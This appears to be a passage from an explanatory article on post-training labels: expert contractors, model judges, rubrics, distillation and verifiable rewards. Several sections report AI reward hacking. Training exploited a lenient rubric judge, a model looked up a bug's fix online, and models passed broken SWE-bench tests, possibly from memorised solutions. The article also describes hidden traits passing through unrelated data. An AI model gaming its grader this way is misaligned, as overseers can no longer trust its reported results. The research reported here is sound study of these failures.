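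Aouad and colleagues derive the same pattern from a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. With standard deviation s, the gain over a random choice cannot exceed

s√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the chance that an answer suits a given prompt. The comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The expected best of that many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The formula also suggests stopping optimisation once K exceeds this logarithm, because going further cannot raise the limit and may only exploit the reward model's errors.

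The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues randomly reversed a third of the labels. This is encouraging for developers whose labellers disagree, but real labellers may share a bias rather than err at random. The group has not tested its law on human preferences. If the law holds for them, a developer with hundreds of thousands of ordinary comparisons has little to gain from collecting more, and would do better to spend the money on better judgements or new kinds of task.

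### From crowd workers to experts

Ouyang and colleagues' labellers could judge responses to most prompts, such as a request for a story about a wise frog, without special training. Of the 19 who answered a survey, more than a third had a master's degree and none had a doctorate. Almost anyone can tell a clear itinerary from a rambling one, but as models improve, their remaining mistakes become harder to see. If two legal memos are fluent and plausible, a labeller without legal training can only record which reads better, and a reward model trained on such choices learns to reward style.

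In October 2026, the Chinese news site Ifeng published *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). It reports that more than a year earlier, people in the industry had begun to worry that progress would level off, because chatbots trained on such ratings sounded clever but weren't reliable enough to use. Software was an exception, since a program can check whether code works. For other kinds of work, AI companies began paying professionals to define a good result. One contractor described a project in which several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria, spending several hours on each task. Like a reward model, a list of criteria lets others apply an expert's judgement to many answers.

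Expert judgement can be demanding. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of models on professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations that took a professional seven hours on average. The experts who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. Other experts compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which, and each comparison took over an hour. The best model tested in 2025 equalled or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, so a typical professional's work was no longer a clearly better example to learn from.

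The group made nine comparisons per task for each model on 220 tasks. At an hour per comparison, evaluating one model takes about 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year. Each judgment can take longer when the work is scientific. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists spent 469 hours producing 109 assessments, an average of 4.3 hours each, of reviews that people and models had written about published papers.

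### Pay and the supply of expert hours

Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Most contractors earn much less. Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies experts to AI developers, claims to pay them an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total, Fortune (2026) reported. The contractor in Ifeng's article first saw an advertisement for copywriting work starting at $45 an hour. Contractors include cooks and osteopaths as well as lawyers and doctors, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

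At $86 an hour, $2 million buys about 23,000 hours of work. If each ranking took an hour, replacing all of InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings with expert ones would cost about $2.9 million, or less than two days of Mercor's total. Expert judgement is costly per item, but a large developer can afford far more of it than OpenAI used in 2022. The shortage may be mainly in narrow specialties, where only a few dozen people can judge an answer and most of them already have demanding jobs.

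Mercor's figures are self-reported and hard to reconcile. The company says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, which would mean an average of only five hours each, but Fortune describes contractors who log from 10 to more than 40 hours. Demand still appears to be growing quickly. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that the annualised AI-training revenue of Handshake, a competitor, rose from $550 million to nearly $1 billion.

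### How far experts agree

Experts do not necessarily agree with each other more than crowd workers do. In GDPval, two experts agreed 71% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's labellers. A single expert's choice is therefore an unreliable label, though GDPval's tasks were much harder, so the similar rates do not mean that expertise is useless.

Raw agreement overstates reliability, because two people choosing at random between two answers agree half the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

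κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. If chance agreement is 50%, InstructGPT's 72.6% gives a kappa of 0.45.

Recent results with experts are in a similar range or lower. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) asked experts whether an answer stated particular claims, and two experts agreed with an average kappa of 0.48. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, was 0.53 and 0.49 for two versions of the question, below the minimums of 0.80 and 0.667 that the researchers had set in advance. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled 90 items from astronomy and reached a kappa of 0.17.

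How much human labelers agree depends heavily on the question. The scientists who assessed reviews agreed almost perfectly on whether a criticism was correct, but only moderately on how significant it was. The almost perfect agreement is partly due to the statistic used, which gives higher values than kappa when one answer is much more common than the other.

Scores can differ even more widely when each expert chooses the criteria. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people trained in grading business-school cases each wrote their own criteria, and their scores for one answer ranged from 0% to 100%. A list of criteria can therefore make grading consistent without making it accurate, because another expert might have written a different list.

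Asking several people to judge each comparison helps if their mistakes are independent. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each labeller finds it with probability q. Two labellers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 72.6% when q is about 84%. A majority of three such labellers would be right 93% of the time, at three times the cost. But if people disagree because they want different things, the comparison has no right answer, and this reasoning doesn't apply.

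Better procedures can also raise agreement. *Thomson* (2026) calls domain experts an "expensive, low-throughput resource" and recommends filling gaps in the instructions before they start work. The paper also recommends that experts label independently before any discussion, then revisit only selected disagreements.

### Working conditions and label quality

The way companies organise this work can make labels worse. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor says that a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that she and her colleagues were not paid for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled at the same time, so contractors also had to compete for tasks. A contractor who stops to check a doubtful fact may therefore lose money. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on data workers in the United States, also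 reports time pressure, inadequate training and unclear performance measures.

Abrupt cancellations may also keep workers from gaining experience with a task. The contractor in Ifeng's article had worked for two days when her project stopped, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. According to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, Mercor contractors accused the company of dismissing them and then offering them other work for much lower pay.

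PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reported that contractors and others filed at least seven class actions after a data breach at Mercor. The plaintiffs allege that the company monitored contractors' computers and shared the resulting data with clients. Mercor disputes the claims. Meta paused its work with the company while it investigated the breach.

Contractors under time pressure also have a reason to let a model do the work. If they do, the developer pays expert rates for a model's judgement and might train its next model to repeat that model's mistakes. None of these studies or news reports measures how often this happens. Checking whether contractors agree may not reveal it, because two people who consult similar models will tend to give the same answer. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, two leading models from different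 companies agreed with a kappa of 0.60, more than three times the kappa between the two human raters.

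## Models as labellers

Some contractors may secretly use models to label data, but developers also replace human labellers with models on purpose. Model-made labels cost little, and developers can produce more of them with more compute. Whether they can replace human labels depends on how often the model is wrong and whether its mistakes follow a pattern.

### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels for harm. The researchers instead wrote 16 principles for a model to apply, one of which is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". They started with a model that human feedback had made helpful, so it would also help with harmful requests.

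In the first stage, the model corrected its own answers. For example, when asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The group then told it to identify anything harmful in that answer, and it wrote that using the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The group next asked for a rewrite, which advised against getting into the network. They repeated the critique and rewrite four times for each request, using a randomly chosen principle each time. People had written 42,496 of the requests and a model another 140,335, so this produced about 730,000 rewrites. The group trained a new model on these rewrites and on ordinary helpful answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewrites were generally less harmful than the original answers.

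In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each request. A feedback model read the request, one of the principles and the two answers, marked A and B, and predicted which letter should come next. If it gave A a probability of 70%, the label was 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. These graded labels worked much better than labels rounded to 1 and 0, probably because the feedback model's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. The group trained a reward model on 182,831 of these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then worked as it had for InstructGPT.

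People still supplied the principles, a few worked examples, many of the requests and all the labels for helpfulness. But the developer could now change what counted as harmful by editing a principle, without collecting tens of thousands of new labels.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. However, the two models learned from labels made under different instructions. The people who labelled harm had picked whichever answer was less harmful, which rewarded evasive replies, while the crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer answers that explained an objection. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better instructions rather than the labelling model's judgement.

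Too much training on these labels made the model overly harsh, or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts.

### A direct comparison with human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared human and model labels more closely. They had PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, compare pairs of responses that people had already compared. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the model's labels, then used each to train a copy of the same small language model. Human evaluators compared the responses of both trained copies with those of the small model's starting version, the baseline.

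| Measure | Baseline | Trained with human labels | Trained with model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | – | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | – | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

Evaluators who compared the two trained models directly had no significant preference for either on summaries or helpfulness. Lee and colleagues estimate that the model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining both kinds of label worked no better than human labels alone.

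PaLM 2 L agreed with the human choice on 78% of the summary pairs, while people agree with each other on 73 to 77% of such pairs. This comparison somewhat favours the model, because it was tested only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident, which are probably easier. The reward model trained on its labels predicted 74.2% of human choices correctly, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. The final summaries were still equally good, so a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to how useful it is in training.

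The labeller did not have to be larger than the model it trained. When the two were the same size, evaluators still preferred the new summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. In another test, the same model was both the starting point for training and the labeller, scoring each reply from 1 to 10. Evaluators preferred the trained version's replies 66% of the time. This may be because recognising a good reply is easier than writing one.

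These were easy to judge, since the summaries averaged about 160 characters and most readers could tell a good one from a bad one. The experiment does not show whether a model can replace the lawyers and doctors that AI companies now pay to assess long professional documents.

### When more labels make up for mistakes

Suppose 55% of travellers prefer itinerary A to itinerary B, which gives A a lead of 10 percentage points. A judge that reports the wrong choice at random 20% of the time will pick A in

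0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 53%

of cases, so the lead shrinks to 6 points. In general, random errors at a rate of ε multiply the lead by 1 − 2ε. The uncertainty in a measured lead falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs about

1/(1 − 2ε)²

noisy labels for each accurate one. That is 1.6 labels for a judge that is right 90% of the time, 2.8 for one that is right 80% of the time, and 25 for one that is right 60% of the time.

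Human labels contain errors too. If InstructGPT's labellers were each right about 84% of the time, as their rate of agreement suggests, they would need 2.2 labels for each accurate one by the same formula. A model judge with 80% accuracy would need only about a quarter more labels than the human labellers, so at a tenth of the price per label it would be much cheaper.

The calculation fails if the errors share a cause. Suppose instead that only 45% of travellers prefer itinerary A, which is the longer of the two. The judge is biased towards long answers, so it picks A in 20% of the cases where a traveller would choose B. A gets 45% plus 20% of the other 55%, or 56% of the labels. Increasing the number of labels from a thousand to a million leaves that share at 56% and makes the developer more certain of the wrong answer.

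Adding more judges has the same limitation. As with human labellers, a majority vote corrects only mistakes that the judges do not share, and judges trained on similar text or on each other's output are likely to share many.

A modest number of human labels can help correct a shared bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes work on combining plentiful but biased model labels with a small set of good human ones. In the example, a thousand human labels would be enough to show that the judge picks A about 11 points too often. The developer could then correct for this in the remaining labels, if the bias is the same for other pairs.

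### Order, length and self-preference

A model's bias towards an answer's position is the easiest bias to detect, because a developer can swap the answers and ask again. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the smallest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times for 56% of pairs, while the largest did so for 18%. The group averaged the two results, which cancels the bias but leaves little information about the affected pairs. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of speech models, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro still favoured the answer in first place by 4.7%, while people showed minimal bias.

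A preference for longer responses is harder to remove. *MTalk-Bench* measured this bias at 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for people, so human labels would reduce it but not eliminate it. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images and found that wordiness affected them even more than order did.

On the same benchmark, judges tended to give higher scores to their own responses. This is hard to interpret because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model's own answer may really be better. Researchers need an outside measure of quality to distinguish this from bias. For example, they could check whether a judge scores its own answers higher than other models' answers that people rated equally good.

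Familiarity may be part of the cause. *Play Favorites* (2025) cites evidence that judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, and a model usually finds its own writing easy to predict. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) investigates response style and post-training data as other possible factors. Labelling an answer as the judge's own or as another model's also biases the judge in both directions, according to the title of *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Removing the author's name may therefore help, but the judge could still recognise a familiar style.

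Self-preference is a greater risk to training when a developer uses a judge to choose between answers from several models, because the judge may keep those that most resemble its own. In Constitutional AI, the same model wrote both answers in each pair, so authorship gave neither an advantage.

### Grading against a rubric

A judge that gives one overall score can easily reward length or a familiar style. Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular question, and train the model on the resulting score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the score as

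r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall is worth 0.9.

One of their questions covers whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, Ksp (a constant that describes how far a salt dissolves), and "immulcifiers". An example answer is "Boric acid dissolves better in ethanol. Like dissolves like: ethanol is polar and benzene is not, and boric acid can form hydrogen bonds with ethanol."

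| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Names ethanol as the better solvent | 1.0 | Yes |
| Contrasts polar ethanol with non-polar benzene | 1.0 | Yes |
| Explains the difference from the chemicals' properties | 0.7 | Yes |
| Discusses the role of Ksp | 0.7 | No |
| Explains the effect of "immulcifiers" | 0.7 | No |
| Avoids treating boric acid as an ionic compound | 0.9 | Yes |
| Adds further examples or detail | 0.3 | No |

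The answer earns 3.6 of 5.3 points, a score of 0.68. Adding paragraphs on Ksp and immulcifiers would raise it to 0.94. But "immulcifier" appears to be a misspelling of "emulsifier" that the model writing the rubric copied from the question, so an answer that correctly said there was no such thing could lose 0.7 points. A lenient judge might give 0.81 to an answer that covered everything else but named benzene as the better solvent.

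Gunjal and colleagues tested the method by training a model with 7 billion parameters on 3,500 medical prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. They evaluated the model on another 1,000 prompts. In the rubric runs below, the judge read the rubric and gave a single score instead of adding up the weights.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
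| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model could therefore write rubrics as useful as the physicians', as long as it had a good answer to work from. People now supplied that answer instead of writing the criteria. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) instead has people choose between reports, and trains a model to write rubrics that rank the preferred report above the rejected one.

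Developers can apply rubrics to several kinds of task at low cost. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run on 402 prompts in which the judge cost about $12 over 50 steps. The technical report for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an open model, describes a judge that marks each criterion for a research report as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied. For other tasks without a checkable answer, the model's developers used a judge that compares each response with a fixed reference.

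### Training against a lenient judge

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to grade answers both in training and in their main tests. If the model had learned to exploit this judge's mistakes during training, those tests might have missed it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for such exploitation by training models against one judge and checking its grades with three leading models from different companies.

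On medical answers from before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. On science answers, it wrongly accepted 19.8% and wrongly rejected 4.4%. Training exploited this leniency. Early in the medical run, all three checkers rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly accepted, and by the end they rejected 65%. As with reward models, accuracy before training poorly predicted accuracy by the end.

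The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the three models rejected only 15 to 21% of newly accepted medical criteria, and the share did not grow. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

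A problem with the rubrics themselves remained even with a better judge. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three checkers chose the trained model's answers over the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but chose the original model's on 78.4% of prompts without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

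Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because the rubrics mainly reward answers for what they include. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, such as a fact or a warning, and under 9% to errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways it could go wrong. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and no human experts took part in the comparison without rubrics. Answers also don't always get longer. In the *Autorubric* run, which used criteria curated by experts, responses became a third shorter while more of them met every criterion.

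### Distillation for post-training

A stronger model can also supply the answers themselves. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, to train six smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 samples. They trained on these samples as they would on human demonstrations, making two to three passes.

This is a small amount of text. Even if every sample filled the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, one pass would cover 26 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Qwen3's pretraining set. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reports that the distilled models did better than small models it trained directly with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce a good solution after the model has found one, which a small model may rarely do on hard problems, whereas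 a solution written by R1 shows the small model every step.

Distillation can quickly bring smaller or later models closer to the best existing one, but the developer of the best model has no stronger model to learn from. When its model cannot yet make a judgement reliably, that developer has to rely on labellers who know less than the model it hopes to build.

### Can a weaker labeller train a stronger model?

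Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They then compared the result with the same large model trained on correct labels. Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak labeller) / (large model with correct labels − weak labeller)

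If the weak labeller scores 60%, the large model scores 90% with correct labels, and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The method worked best on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When a model at the level of GPT-2 labelled the training data for GPT-4, ordinary training recovered about a quarter of the gap. Adding a term to the loss that let the student keep its own confident predictions when they conflicted with the labels raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest labellers recovered almost nothing. In predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. The poor result on preferences matters most here, because they are the kind of label this method would need to replace.

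A student can surpass its labeller because it already knows a great deal from pretraining. If the labels are right often enough to convey the task, the student can use that knowledge where they are wrong. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) calls this pseudo-label correction, as distinct from coverage expansion, in which the student extends what it has learned to new kinds of example. Neither process gives the student knowledge that was missing from its pretraining.

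A student can ignore a labeller's random mistakes, but it can learn to predict consistent ones and so reproduce them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) is compatible with this. It concludes from theory that the weak labeller must be accurate on new examples and have well-calibrated confidence, and that the student should stop training before it overfits to the labels. A model may also find a human expert's mistakes harder to recognise than GPT-2's, so the OpenAI results are only a rough guide to how well people could supervise a model that knows more than they do.

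### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher model's answers may be unsafe to train on even after they have been checked for mistakes. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with an animal, such as cats, then had it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes acquired the same preference. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), which describes the experiment, a student might begin a reply with "Purrfect!" and name cats as its favourite animal.

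The effect depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same base model, or a very similar one. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the parameters the two models share. The instruction to love cats slightly changes how the teacher produces every kind of output, including numbers. When a student with the same parameters learns to imitate those numbers, its parameters shift in a way that makes it more like the teacher in other ways too. The numbers have no such connection with cats in a model with different parameters.

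Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Another group later found it in a small Gemma model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect may be less of a concern for developers who train all of a model's parameters. The explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

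DeepSeek's distilled models do not share a base with their teacher, because they started from Qwen and Llama models. The risk is greater for a company that trains each new version on output from another version of the same model. A filter that removes wrong answers or mentions of cats would not help, since the numbers contain neither. Using a teacher with a different base model would be a more direct precaution, if the developer has a good enough one.

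## Automatically checked tasks as a source of labels

People and models become unreliable labellers when a task is harder than any they could do themselves. An automatic checker avoids this problem because it can compare a number with a known answer, or run software against a set of tests, without knowing how to find the answer or write the software. Researchers call the resulting score a verifiable reward. To train on it, a developer needs tasks, checkers and compute, but nobody has to write a solution or choose between two answers.

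### From attempts to labels

The model makes a group of attempts at each task, and the checker scores them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It calculates an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an attempt's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The table gives the advantages in a group of 16 attempts, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

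| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

When all 16 attempts get the same reward, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the software adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. The model therefore learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails.

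More attempts can rescue a hard task. If the model passes a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a pass rate of 2%, 16 attempts give a 28% chance of at least one success, 64 attempts give 73%, and 128 give 92%. At a pass rate of 0.1%, even 64 attempts give only 6%. A developer can use more compute to get labels for hard tasks, but the compute needed grows quickly as the tasks get harder.

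### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-documented early success of this method. It trained its experimental model R1-Zero from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3 Base, using maths, programming and logic questions without any worked solutions. Half of the reward was for a correct answer, which was checked automatically, either by a rule that compared the final answer with the known one or by a compiler that ran the model's program against prepared tests. The other half was for presenting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

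Each update used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, so the full run of 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million graded attempts. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are well above the average for human competitors.

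The model's answers also grew longer, and it more often checked its work or tried another approach. In one attempt at an equation with nested square roots, it stopped partway through its algebra, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and started again. The team had not trained it on demonstrations of this behavior, although its pretraining text may well have contained people correcting themselves. Some of the growth in length came from a higher limit. After 8,200 updates, the team doubled the maximum length of an answer, and both length and accuracy jumped.

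R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. To make R1, the final model, the team added several thousand demonstrations at the start and further training on general tasks later. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME. Guo and colleagues conclude that the key to such results is hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute, rather than large-scale human annotation. If they are right, this kind of training avoids the shortage of text but needs good tasks.

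### What a task costs

Developers now train models on much more than exam questions. They buy or build environments. An environment, such as a copy of Airbnb's website, defines the actions a model can take and their effects. A task adds a prompt, such as a request for the cheapest two-bedroom listing on certain dates, and a grader that checks the result.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter published Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people at AI developers and companies that build environments. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex software tasks cost as much as $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. One copy may support hundreds of tasks, so an expensive environment might add only about $1,000 to each task's cost.

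Training on a task usually costs more than the task itself. The start-up Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 of compute training on each task, so a faulty grader in a $200 task may waste twelve times the task's price.

Interviewees described quality control as the main bottleneck. One founder said that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage, and that their work is hard to check. A researcher worried that contractors might use language models to write the tasks, which is also a concern with other expert labels.

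Tasks also have to match the model's ability. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A good collection still includes some tasks the model cannot yet do, because they may become useful later in training.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, a study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show how quickly a fixed collection of tasks can become too easy. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a standard set of maths problems for 20 epochs, with eight attempts at each problem. The share of training spent on problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Unlike a page of text, which loses value after a model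 has read it several times, a task loses value once the model can do it, even if it has never seen that task. Developers therefore need to keep adding harder tasks, even to a large collection.

### When the checker is wrong

The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of a good task. A model asked to fix a bug might look up the solution online, or find the fix in a later version of the code that the task's builder forgot to remove. The grader would then give full marks, and training would make the trick more common.

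Hard tasks require especially accurate checkers. Suppose a model solves a task 2% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, the checker accepts 200 right answers and 196 wrong ones, so almost half of the attempts reinforced in training are wrong. If the model solved the task half the time, only about 2% of the answers accepted by the same checker would be wrong.

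Two audits by OpenAI suggest that faulty checkers are common. They examined benchmarks, which developers use to test models, but the tasks resemble those used for training. In each task, a model must change real software, and hidden tests check the result.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a benchmark of 500 problems, and three engineers had already reviewed each one. OpenAI had at least six engineers re-examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). This percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the problems its model solved least reliably, but the 82 flawed problems are still more than 16% of the 500.

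In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One problem was to make an existing program for drawing software diagrams show type information. The hidden tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem never mentioned, so any solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the problem did not specify.

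Suppose a developer trained on the diagram problem, and all 16 attempts fixed the program but only one used the expected name. GRPO would give that attempt an advantage of +3.87 and the other 15 an advantage of −0.26, so training would reward a lucky guess or knowledge of the original code rather than skill at fixing the program. OpenAI found signs of such knowledge when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required, along with the software version that had introduced it.

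OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have guessed unstated requirements, memorized the original solutions, or passed tests that were too weak. Engineers found weak tests, which can accept an incomplete solution, in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents found them in 4.1%. Weak tests are particularly harmful in training because they reward unfinished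 work.

### Automating the supply of tasks

If experts have to write every task, their labour still limits the supply of labels. Formal mathematics can reduce the need for that labour, because a proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. A model can propose a statement and try to prove or disprove it, and a proof either way provides a reliable label. But the software cannot check whether a formal statement captures the question a mathematician had in mind, or whether the answer would interest anyone, so people still have to judge which statements are worth proving.

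In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both invents programming tasks and solves them. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. For example, a program might reverse a word and remove its vowels, turning "Lima" into "mL". The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces "mL", or write a program from examples of inputs and outputs. Running the code supplies the correct output and checks the model's answers, so there is no need for a separate answer key, which could contain errors.

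The model also earns a reward for inventing tasks of suitable difficulty. If its average success rate on a new task is r, the reward is

- 0, if r is 0 or 1
- 1 − r, otherwise

The model receives a reward of 0.875 for proposing a task that it solves in one of eight attempts, and no reward if it solves the task in all eight or in none. This rule favours tasks that the model rarely solves, which produce some of the largest advantages under GRPO.

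The method raised the average maths score of an ordinary Qwen model with 7 billion parameters by 10.9 points, and that of a version specialised in code by 15.2. The resulting system scored 1.8 points higher on average in maths and programming than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples. Larger models gained more, with an increase of 5.7 points for 3 billion parameters and 13.2 for 14 billion.

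The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle applies only to the reinforcement learning, since the starting models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code. The reward also measures difficulty rather than usefulness, so a program with hundreds of tedious arithmetic steps might earn a high reward without teaching the model much. Zhao and colleagues tell the model to vary its tasks, but this does not ensure that the tasks resemble anything people need. A Llama model trained with the method also produced some worrying reasoning.

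Models can also write whole environments, with mixed results. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many developers have a model write a copy of a website, do little checking, and end up with a copy too buggy to use. Models may be more helpful for checking tasks. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI had agents run tests, read the code and study failed attempts. Human reviewers agreed with the agents' description of the flaws in 74% of cases, and "sound" was never their most common verdict on a flagged task. Such agents could reduce the cost of checking tasks, although they missed many of the weak tests.

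### How returns grow with compute

A developer who has enough tasks also needs to know how much more compute will help. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, investigated this in experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They found that a model's pass rate on unseen problems follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C₀/C)^B)

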